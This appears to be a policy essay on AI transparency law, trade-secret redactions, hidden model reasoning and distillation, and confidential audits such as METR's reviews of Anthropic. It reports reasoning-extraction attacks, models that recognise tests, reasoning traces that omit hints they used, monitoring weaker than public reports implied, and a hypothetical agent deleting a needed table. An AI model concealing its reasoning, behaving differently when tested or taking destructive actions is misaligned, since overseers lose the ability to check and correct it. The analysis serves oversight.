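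On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. To get an injunction before trial, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had mostly described the industry. It hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

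Describing a trade secret in a public lawsuit is awkward, but courts can receive evidence under seal. xAI pointed out in its motion that courts had protected AI training data in other cases, so it could probably have described its trade secrets more specifically.

On the speech argument, Bernal treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people choose between products. His example was a person who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. He applied an intermediate test, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. A more lenient test exists for factual, uncontroversial disclosures, but Bernal noted that the Supreme Court has made limited use of it outside misleading advertising. Even under the intermediate test, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since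 evidence at trial might show that the summaries don't help consumers much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the order. Bernal found the vagueness claim premature and observed that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarizes xAI's argument that the state had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", and that this isn't enough to justify compelled speech. California's lawyers replied that the information helps people compare systems and see where biases might come from, and that xAI still hadn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal.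 Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports the state, compares the summary to an ingredient label.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information ends. The ingredient label is a partial answer because it lists what is in the food without giving the recipe. But AB 2013's list of 12 topics is explicitly incomplete, which makes the limit harder to identify. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

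The less detail California requires in training data summaries, the easier it is to answer the trade secret claim, but the harder it is to show that the law helps anyone. Among the summaries published so far, OpenAI's puts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and it is hard to see what a rival could copy from that. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI's property claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted summaries like this one. But an illustrator couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI had trained on a particular drawing, and a researcher couldn't check whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

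The ruling could affect other laws too. Hattingh expects SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act to be safer than AB 2013 because they address catastrophic risks and let companies withhold trade secrets. The trade secret exemption should help against the property argument, but a company with no secrets to protect could still object to compelled speech. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's speech theories would call both laws into question. The court could also uphold some of AB 2013's disclosure topics and block others. It made a similar split in November, when it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

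### Who should review redactions

The right to redact trade secrets makes SB 53 easier to defend in court, but it can also help a company avoid scrutiny. Hattingh made this argument in 2025 about draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, all of which let developers redact their safety frameworks.

A valid redaction can hide something the public needs. Suppose a company invents a cheap, effective way to test for dangerous abilities, and a rival could copy it after hearing the basic idea. The company could lawfully remove the whole description, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. A company could also use a doubtful trade secret claim to hide something embarrassing. The definition of a trade secret is so broad that the company will usually have some argument, and if nobody can challenge the redaction, even a weak argument is enough.

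Developers reasonably reply that publishing a secret destroys it permanently, and that competitors are better able than the public to use technical details. xAI argues that companies will invest less in new methods if they can't protect them, and that reports on how a model performs are more useful to consumers than details of how the company built it. Hattingh agrees that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law should protect them. These are reasons to keep secrets from competitors, but not to keep them from a regulator bound to confidentiality or to treat the company's own judgment as final.

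The mildest safeguard is to require companies to give reasons for what they remove. SB 53 does this, but only as far as the reasons don't reveal the secret. Hattingh found that none of the draft bills specified what counts as a sufficient justification. A company could write that it had removed "proprietary testing details" and tell readers almost nothing. In a better notice, the company would state which risk the missing passage concerns, roughly how much it removed, and whether the passage contains results that weaken the published conclusion.

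A regulator with the full text can check such a notice. California doesn't require companies to routinely submit their unredacted versions. The other three bills let state officials request the full version but didn't require them to, and didn't specify what officials could do if they disagreed. A right to request documents will achieve little if the office has nobody with the time or skill to read them.

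Hattingh therefore proposes a formal review in which the developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would publish a corrected version if it lost. Some American rules on hazardous chemicals and fracking already make companies justify their secrecy claims if the state challenges them. The Illinois and Michigan drafts relied partly on private auditors to check redactions, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed claims.

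Hattingh would also bar companies from redacting a trade secret when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk or the company's plans for managing it. Companies could still withhold dangerous details on security grounds. Hattingh considers this limit on trade secret redactions more important than the review procedure, and wants states to adopt it early. Under *Monsanto*, a law that always protects trade secrets might lead companies to expect permanent secrecy, which would make a stricter law harder to pass later. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on publishing cigarette ingredients, partly because tobacco companies had long been able to keep them secret.

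That risk is real, but it probably matters less for AI than for tobacco. *Monsanto* gave no such protection to data submitted after the law had changed. Also, a cigarette recipe can stay valuable for decades, while many details of an AI model are out of date within a year or two. The review procedure seems more urgent. Without it, the developer would decide whether the public needs to know its secret, and Hattingh concedes that the public-interest rule might then make little difference.

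A reviewer also has options between publishing a passage and leaving it blacked out. For the secret safety test, the reviewer could let the company keep the method private but require it to publish what the test measured, how often the model failed, and whether an independent expert had found the method sound.

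## What disclosure costs developers

Anyone who reviews a redaction has to weigh the public's interest against the harm publication would do to the company. Developers mostly cite four drawbacks: rivals copy their methods, attackers learn their weaknesses, people sue them, and staff spend time preparing documents. There is good evidence that rivals copy model outputs, but much less evidence that publishing test results or safety policies has made a developer lose business.

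### The evidence for each cost

**Copying.** Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. They wanted Claude's answers, which aren't in a system card. As LawAI points out, someone who copies a model this way sees only what it writes, so the companies didn't get Claude's weights or code. These campaigns are a reason to look for suspicious accounts, but not to withhold error rates. The claim that published documents would help rivals copy a model rests mostly on assertion. xAI, for example, couldn't persuade a judge that a summary of its training data would reveal any particular secret. A full training recipe would help a rival, but transparency laws rarely require one.

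Publishing a weakness can help attackers. How long hiding it protects anyone depends mainly on whether others will find it anyway and how quickly the developer can fix it.

A list of training data could help copyright holders sue. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that publishing private training data could expose developers to serious legal risks. But withholding this information hasn't prevented lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, two years before California required summaries of training data. A lawsuit that costs a developer money may also rightly compensate an author for the use of a book. A more worrying possibility is that companies might avoid tests whose results could end up in court. This is plausible but hard to measure, because outsiders can't see which tests a company decided not to run.

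If ten people, each costing $500,000 a year, spend three months on a system card, their time costs $1.25 million. That is 0.25 per cent of revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold for large developers, and 25 per cent for a start-up with $5 million in revenue. The salaries and hours are only illustrative, but this difference is a good reason to give small companies lighter duties.

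### When companies disclose voluntarily

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why companies might voluntarily reveal even mediocre results. Suppose the quality of competing products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its product's quality and can prove it, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If nobody discloses, every product sells for 50. A company with a quality of 90 would rather prove it and charge 90, and every other company above 50 has the same incentive. Once those companies disclose, buyers know that the remaining products lie between 0 and 50, so they pay only 25 for them. Now every company above 25 wants to disclose. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by disclosing.

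Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a cost, *c*. Suppose companies above some quality *t* disclose. The silent ones have an average quality of *t*/2, so that is what buyers pay for them. A company exactly at *t* earns *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't. At the threshold these are equal:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

The last column of the table changes one assumption: buyers believe what companies publish but don't notice when a company publishes nothing, so they keep paying 50 for its product. A company then discloses only if its quality is above 50 + *c*.

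| Cost of disclosing | Who discloses if buyers notice silence | Price of a silent product | Who discloses if buyers don't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone above 0 | 0 | Everyone above 50 |
| 10 | Everyone above 20 | 10 | Everyone above 60 |
| 30 | Everyone above 60 | 30 | Everyone above 80 |
| 50 or more | Nobody | 50 | Nobody |

When disclosure is expensive, buyers can no longer conclude from a company's silence that its product is bad. If disclosure costs 30, a company whose product has a quality of 55 earns 25 by disclosing and 30 by staying silent, although its product is better than average. A company whose product has a quality of 5 also stays silent. Buyers can't tell the two apart, so the worse company has good reason to exaggerate the cost of disclosure.

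### Where the theory fails for AI

Few consumers know that system cards exist, so most don't notice when an AI company stays silent and can't hold it against the company. In the model, half of all companies would then stay silent even if disclosure were free. Business customers are more likely to ask questions, which may be why the top scorers in the Transparency Index mainly sell to businesses.

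The theory also assumes that companies can't lie, that they know their own quality, and that quality is a single number. An AI developer that hasn't tested for a risk has no results to disclose, and outsiders may not know whether it ran the test. A model can be excellent at programming and poor at protecting privacy, so its developer can publish only the flattering result.

An AI system sometimes harms people other than its buyer. For example, a bank chooses its credit model, but applicants suffer if the model is unfair, so the bank may not pay more for a fairer one. Disclosure probably costs the leading developers most, because rivals most want to copy their methods.

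These failures strengthen the case for compulsory disclosure, but they don't justify every requirement. In the worked example, disclosure changes what each company earns but doesn't improve the products. If every company had to disclose at a cost of 30, that money would be wasted unless the information led someone to choose a better product or fix a fault.

### Hidden reasoning

The commercial cost of disclosure is easiest to see with model reasoning. Before they answer, many models write out their working, sometimes at great length, in a reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading developers, states that companies typically obscure the full text. Many show a summary instead. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but starting with Claude 4 that May, it summarized longer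 passages.

Developers worry about distillation, which Helen Toner (2026) defined for the US Senate as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train a different one. A rival sends thousands of questions and trains its own model to imitate the responses. A model trained only on the answer to a mathematics problem learns the right result, but one that also sees the reasoning learns how to break the problem down and catch mistakes. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research in which models trained on such text matched or beat the originals at a fraction of the cost.

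Distillation is also an ordinary way to make a cheaper model. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that companies use it on their own models and that some sell tools for it. These legitimate uses make abuse hard to detect, because a student and a competitor may send the same request.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, the company accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to "imitation frontier AI models" (quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that by November the company was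 acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

Both companies emphasize safety as well as competition. A copied model may keep dangerous skills, such as finding ways to break into computers, but lose the original's training to refuse harmful requests. *Hiding in Plain Sight* cites evidence that this often happens. But secrecy here serves both safety and profit, so outsiders can't tell from a company's safety argument how much it would disclose without competitors.

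### How much hiding the reasoning helps

Anthropic states that Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. It documents the 16 million exchanges they collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools. Hiding a model's reasoning wouldn't stop a rival from collecting the finished code.

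The evidence conflicts on whether showing only summaries of a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy. In an internal OpenAI study, models trained on exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries. Webindia123 reports that the advantage persisted after further reinforcement learning when the models had more computing power to work on their answers. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained with the help of summaries could end up about as good as one trained on full reasoning. That experiment used small models and didn't target the companies' most capable ones, so the result may not apply to them. OpenAI's study addresses the concern more directly, but OpenAI has an interest in the result. Hiding the exact reasoning probably slows some copying, but summaries don't reliably prevent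 it.

Developers have also become better at keeping the text hidden. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards, and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data collected by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. These defences also affect some honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests (under 1,000 per million), but that Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request it has blocked.

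### What users and researchers lose

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that people who run AI agents lose the most when developers hide a model's reasoning, and adds that users pay for the text they can't see. Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a database, and the agent decides that a table of old invoices is unnecessary. Someone reading its reasoning could stop it before it deletes the table. Without the reasoning, the company may not notice the mistake until the invoices are missing.

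When developers hide a model's reasoning, chatbot users lose a way to follow and check an answer, although the experiments on explanations suggest that many wouldn't notice a mistake in it. Researchers lose more. Schoen and colleagues edited models' reasoning to learn how awareness of a test affected their behaviour, and an outsider who can see only summaries can't repeat that experiment. Hiding the reasoning can also endanger users' secrets. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes research that recovered personal data and login credentials from hidden reasoning in logs that programmers had shared publicly.

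Even the full reasoning would be an imperfect record of what the model did. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, and a faithful account would have said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These are old models, and newer ones may do better or worse. But a developer that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily reward an accurate account of how the model reached them. A trace that describes deleting the invoices is a good reason to stop the agent, but a harmless-looking trace is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

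Developers may be able to disclose something between a model's full reasoning and a short summary. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed self-talk from models' reasoning and rearranged the intermediate conclusions. People could still follow the argument, but models trained on the revised text learned less from it. The method targets training by imitation, so a rival might overcome it by adding reinforcement learning. Developers could also give verified business customers the full reasoning of the customers' own agents, under a contract that forbids training on it. Such a contract is easier to enforce against a verified customer than against someone with thousands of fake accounts.

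### The case against relying on secrecy

Computer security researchers have long criticized "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy stole the whole system. In modern encryption, anyone may study the method, and only the key is secret. If the key leaks, its owner can replace it without redesigning the method.

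Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to using secrecy as the main defence. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and an attacker may find it first. Secrecy also keeps away people who would have reported the flaw and stops other developers from learning to avoid it. OpenAI's early protections for hidden reasoning fit this criticism. Ordinary customers couldn't read the reasoning, but the company's own test attacks extracted reasoning from an earlier request more than half the time and from the current request 22.9 per cent of the time.

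Publication helps only if someone studies the system and fixes its flaws. Security researchers therefore usually tell the company privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Hall and colleagues note that the wider move towards openness doesn't appear to have crippled the security industry, despite companies' warnings about lost innovation. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much any particular company lost through openness.

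The history of anonymized data supports both sides. Organizations such as AOL and Netflix published records without names, and researchers showed they could still identify some of the people. Experts had already raised doubts, but these demonstrations persuaded organizations to be more careful. Nobody could take back the published data, though, and the same would be true of private information in a published training set.

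The comparison with computer security is weakest when a fault has no quick fix. A software company can often correct the faulty code and send out an update. An AI developer may have to retrain the model or add a filter, and a slightly different prompt may still get through. If there is still no fix when the agreed delay ends, publishing the full details gives attackers a method that works. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for this reason. They also point out that publishing the measure a system optimizes can make it easier to game, and that it may be unclear whom to warn about a fault. If a model repeats private training data, for example, the leak affects the people described in the data as well as the developer.

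These differences justify withholding working instructions for an attack, but not hiding that the weakness exists, how serious it is, or what users can do in the meantime. Many faults aren't useful to attackers. If a credit model underrates people who have recently moved house, disclosing the fault mainly helps those people and the bank.

### Which information to publish first

The table ranks information by how strong the case is for publishing it, given its value to the public and the commercial cost of disclosing it. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these costs.

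| Information | Public value | Commercial cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known faults, error rates and usage limits | High | Low | People can avoid or challenge mistakes, and rivals learn little about building the model |
| Risk tests and their results | High | Low to medium | Experts can check safety claims, while the developer can keep a new test method private |
| Overall figures on use, complaints and incidents | High | Low to medium | They can reveal harms that tests missed, but also tell rivals about the market |
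| A broad summary of training data | Medium | Low to medium | It helps people look for bias and copyright problems, but may prompt lawsuits |
| System prompts | Medium | Low to medium | They show what the company told the model to do, but may contain useful engineering |
| Full reasoning | Medium, but high for people running agents | High | It can warn of trouble, but rivals can train on it |
| Exact data lists and training methods | Low for most people, high for some experts | High | Rivals could copy them directly |
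| Model weights and code | Low for most people, high for some experts | Very high | Rivals could run the model themselves, and the developer couldn't undo the release |

The low cost of disclosing known faults excludes lost sales, as does *c* in the worked example. Counting lost sales would give the companies with the worst products the strongest claim to secrecy.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identified a lack of public information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Most of what outsiders need to know about these subjects falls in the first four rows of the table. Developers are therefore withholding a lot of information that they could publish with fairly little burden, and the threat of distillation explains little of that withholding.

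## How experts examine systems under confidentiality

A developer can show an expert much of what it is reluctant to publish. The public then has to rely on the expert, so it needs to know how much the expert saw and whether the developer could influence the conclusion. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how this works in unusual detail, because METR published its terms of access along with its findings.

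### What each kind of access reveals

An expert with black-box access chooses a system's inputs and sees only its outputs. This is enough to test the credit model in the loan example with altered applications. Consistently lower scores for one postcode would prove that the model has a fault, but wouldn't show what caused it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. With it, an auditor can test an AI system before it harms anyone and can easily repeat a question many times. The paper describes the results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that claim is too strong for models that can recognise a test. The auditor also has to trust that the company has provided the version its customers use, and the results don't show how the system would respond to questions the auditor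 didn't think to ask.

With white-box access, an expert can also see the model's weights and the values it computes while answering. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued for such access when most outside audits of leading models relied only on questions. Experts can use these numbers to search for failures systematically instead of guessing, and may be able to tell which information affected an answer, such as the postcode in a loan application. But a large model has billions of these numbers, and researchers can interpret only some of what they find.

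**Retraining.** An expert who can retrain a model, or test a version without its safeguards, can learn more about what it could do if those safeguards failed. Someone who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or its safeguards are blocking it. The expert could also retrain the credit model without postcodes and see whether the disparity disappears. Retraining shows what a model could do, but not how often it would do it in ordinary use. Failing to bring out a skill also doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

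**Reading records and interviewing staff.** Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access, which covers training methods, internal test results and other information about how the company built and released the system. Only this kind of access could show that the credit company knew about the postcode problem in March and kept selling the model until October. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But a company can leave out a document, and staff may not have written down every decision.

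These kinds of access let experts check different things. An expert who has the model's weights but no company records can't tell whether managers ignored a warning. With only the records, the expert has to rely on whatever tests the company chose to run.

### How sure an audit can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Its lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI companies. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks by outsiders, who use deep and secure access to non-public information to examine a developer's systems, practices, and claims about safety and security.

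The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and a sound model can still be dangerous if the company secures it poorly.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

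- **Level 1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about particular systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
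- **Level 3** takes still less on trust. It isn't yet feasible, either technically or organizationally.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

To reach the top levels, auditors would need a way to notice what a company hasn't shown them. One idea is compute accounting, or tracking where a company's computing power went. If the disclosed training runs and customer traffic account for only 70 per cent of it, the auditor should ask about the rest. Auditors could also sample logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and give employees a protected way to contact them.

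The levels would help readers because "independently audited" can currently mean anything from a week of questions to months inside the company. But people from organizations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the paper, and those organizations could gain influence or business from the proposal. According to the paper, today's best practice cannot rule out serious deception. A Level 1 audit is therefore useful for finding honest mistakes, but it is weak evidence that a company isn't hiding something.

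### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. Anthropic argued in one section that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

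METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

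That is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees the risk is low" suggests. If a model is safe only because it isn't yet capable of causing a catastrophe, that reassurance no longer applies once the developer builds a stronger one. Anthropic had new unreleased models in August and September, so by the time the review came out on 20 October, its conclusion about the July models was already less useful for judging the models running inside the company.

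After reading the withheld examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring, the checks meant to catch a model misbehaving, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for leaving the examples out, since a detailed account of what monitoring misses could help someone misuse a model. But someone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even though no sentence in it was false. METR corrected that impression without publishing the examples, which is probably the clearest benefit of confidential access in this case.

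The same review also shows that such access guarantees little. Jurkovic and colleagues could compare the public version with the internal one but couldn't check the internal one against Anthropic's systems or records. They would probably have missed a failure that the company's staff had overlooked or left out of both versions.

When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, it saw five passages that were left out of the public version and assessed the redactions as well as the argument. California does not routinely check the redactions companies make under SB 53, but an outside evaluator can do some of this checking when a company agrees.

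### When the public gets the verdict but not the evidence

METR got much deeper access for its next assessment, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October, METR received test scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and spoke with researchers who could explain them.

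Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Benchmark scores gave a central estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore relied on other evidence too. Readers cannot follow that part of the argument, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

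This reason is fairly convincing, unlike a general complaint about trade secrets. A method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to a competitor, and if faster research is dangerous, publishing the method would increase the danger. METR still considered the result unsatisfactory, and Brinsa quotes its view that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic could reduce that reliance without publishing anything, by showing the same evidence to a second evaluator or a government office.

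Anthropic's public and private reports also differed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have described this better than "less than two".

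The wording matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to decide whether its models have crossed an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so auditors should start by producing better evidence about the risks. Publishing that evidence would let rival companies copy useful safety methods and let scientists with no stake in the industry join the debate. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, which makes it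 harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

Cotra's example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

Brundage and colleagues put more weight on verified conclusions that outsiders can rely on without seeing everything. The two approaches suit different questions. An auditor can check a claim such as "we tested this model before release" and report the answer in one sentence. Whether a model has hidden aims is still an open scientific question, so the auditor's answer is worth little to someone who can't see the reasoning. If a company redacts the evidence on a question like this, it removes most of the audit's value.

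### Ways to examine a secret without publishing it

| Method | How it protects the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | The expert promises secrecy, and the company can sue over a leak | The same agreement may stop the expert from publishing a finding |
| Supervised reading room | The expert reads the material on site and can't take a copy | The work is slow, and the company may see what the expert looks at |
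| Confidential filing | The company sends a document to officials who must keep it secret | The company writes the document, and officials may lack time to check it |
| Access on request | A reviewer approves each researcher's plan before opening the data | The process can take months, and outsiders may not know what to request |
| Secure enclave | Protected hardware runs the test and releases only agreed results | Both sides have to trust the hardware and its maker |
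| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it | It is slow for large models and covers only the exact statement |

Most outside testing of AI relies on contracts that each company negotiates separately and seldom publishes. Because a contract only penalizes leaks after they happen, the evaluator's own security matters too. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

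Evaluators are still attractive targets for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and used up its credits. In May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but regards both incidents as near misses. A company with valuable weights therefore has a fair reason to keep them on its own machines and have experts examine them there.

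In American patent cases, courts often let the other side's expert read source code only on a computer without an internet connection and print only limited excerpts. Companies planning a merger similarly use a "clean team", a group that may study a competitor's confidential figures but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage.

Under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, developers already send officials documents that the public can't read. Officials can compel a company to file and penalize it for lying, which no private evaluator can do. But as in METR's October review, the reader starts from the company's own account. A filing is much more useful if officials can follow up with questions or an inspection.

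**Access on request.** Medical researchers have for years studied drug companies' trial data by requesting access to it. A 2001 article on a trial in adolescents described the antidepressant paroxetine as effective and generally well tolerated. Le Noury and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, obtained the trial's underlying data from the manufacturer, GSK, and found that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and had caused serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. GSK let them see individual patients' records only through a remote screen, which slowed the work but kept the records under GSK's control.

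AI developers could offer something similar for their safety tests. The main obstacle is that outside researchers can't request records they don't know exist. A drug trial has a protocol that lists in advance what the trial will measure, so an outsider can notice a missing result. AI companies rarely publish such a list. If they published the name and date of every major safety test, researchers could request the right records, and competitors would learn little.

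A **secure enclave** is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs a program without letting even the machine's owner see inside. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads the test questions, and both agree beforehand on what may come out, such as an overall score. The evaluator can't copy the model, and the developer can't see the questions and train its next model to pass them. The hardware also produces a signed record of which program it ran.

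Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of this approach by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using software from the non-profit OpenMined and Nvidia's H100 chips. So far the partners have tried it only on small systems that no customer uses. An enclave also limits the expert to the agreed test, so an expert who sees a strange score can't inspect the model to find out why unless both sides planned for it.

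### A worked example with a zero-knowledge proof

Suppose a company sells a medical chatbot and refuses to let anyone see its weights. An expert wants to know how often it gives a wrong drug dose. The expert could simply ask it questions over the internet, but the company might answer them with a better model than the one it sells. A zero-knowledge proof can rule that out:

1. **The company commits to a model.** It publishes a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't later find different weights that match it.
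2. **The expert sends 200 questions.** The company learns what they are only now, so it can't have adjusted the model to suit them.
3. **The company answers and proves each answer.** Along with each answer it sends a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it.
4. **The expert checks the proofs and marks the answers.** If 14 are wrong, the expert can publish an error rate of 7 per cent for the model with that code.
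5. **Someone checks the product.** Customers or a regulator later ask for proofs of some ordinary answers, to see whether the company is still using the same model.

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) measured how long the third step takes and how large the proofs are. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, the system produced a proof of less than 200 kilobytes in just under 15 minutes. At one proof per answer, the company would need up to 50 hours to prove all 200 answers one after another, while a chatbot normally answers in seconds. All 200 proofs would take up less than 40 megabytes.

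Fifty hours is practical for a single audit, but proving every answer given to every customer would take far too much computing time, so the fifth step has to rely on samples. The largest models are also much bigger than the one measured. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours per answer on the same equipment, though newer methods and more computers would shorten this.

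A proof is also only as useful as the statement it proves. In this example, it shows which model produced the answers, but not whether the expert asked good questions or whether the chatbot would behave the same way if nothing suggested it was being tested. It can't reveal a problem nobody was looking for, though a curious person reading internal records might find one. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore best for narrow claims that a company could otherwise fake, and can't replace the kind of access METR had.

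### Who pays and who chooses the auditor

Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their finances, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. AI audits could have the same problem. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board to set standards for auditors of public companies and inspect their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

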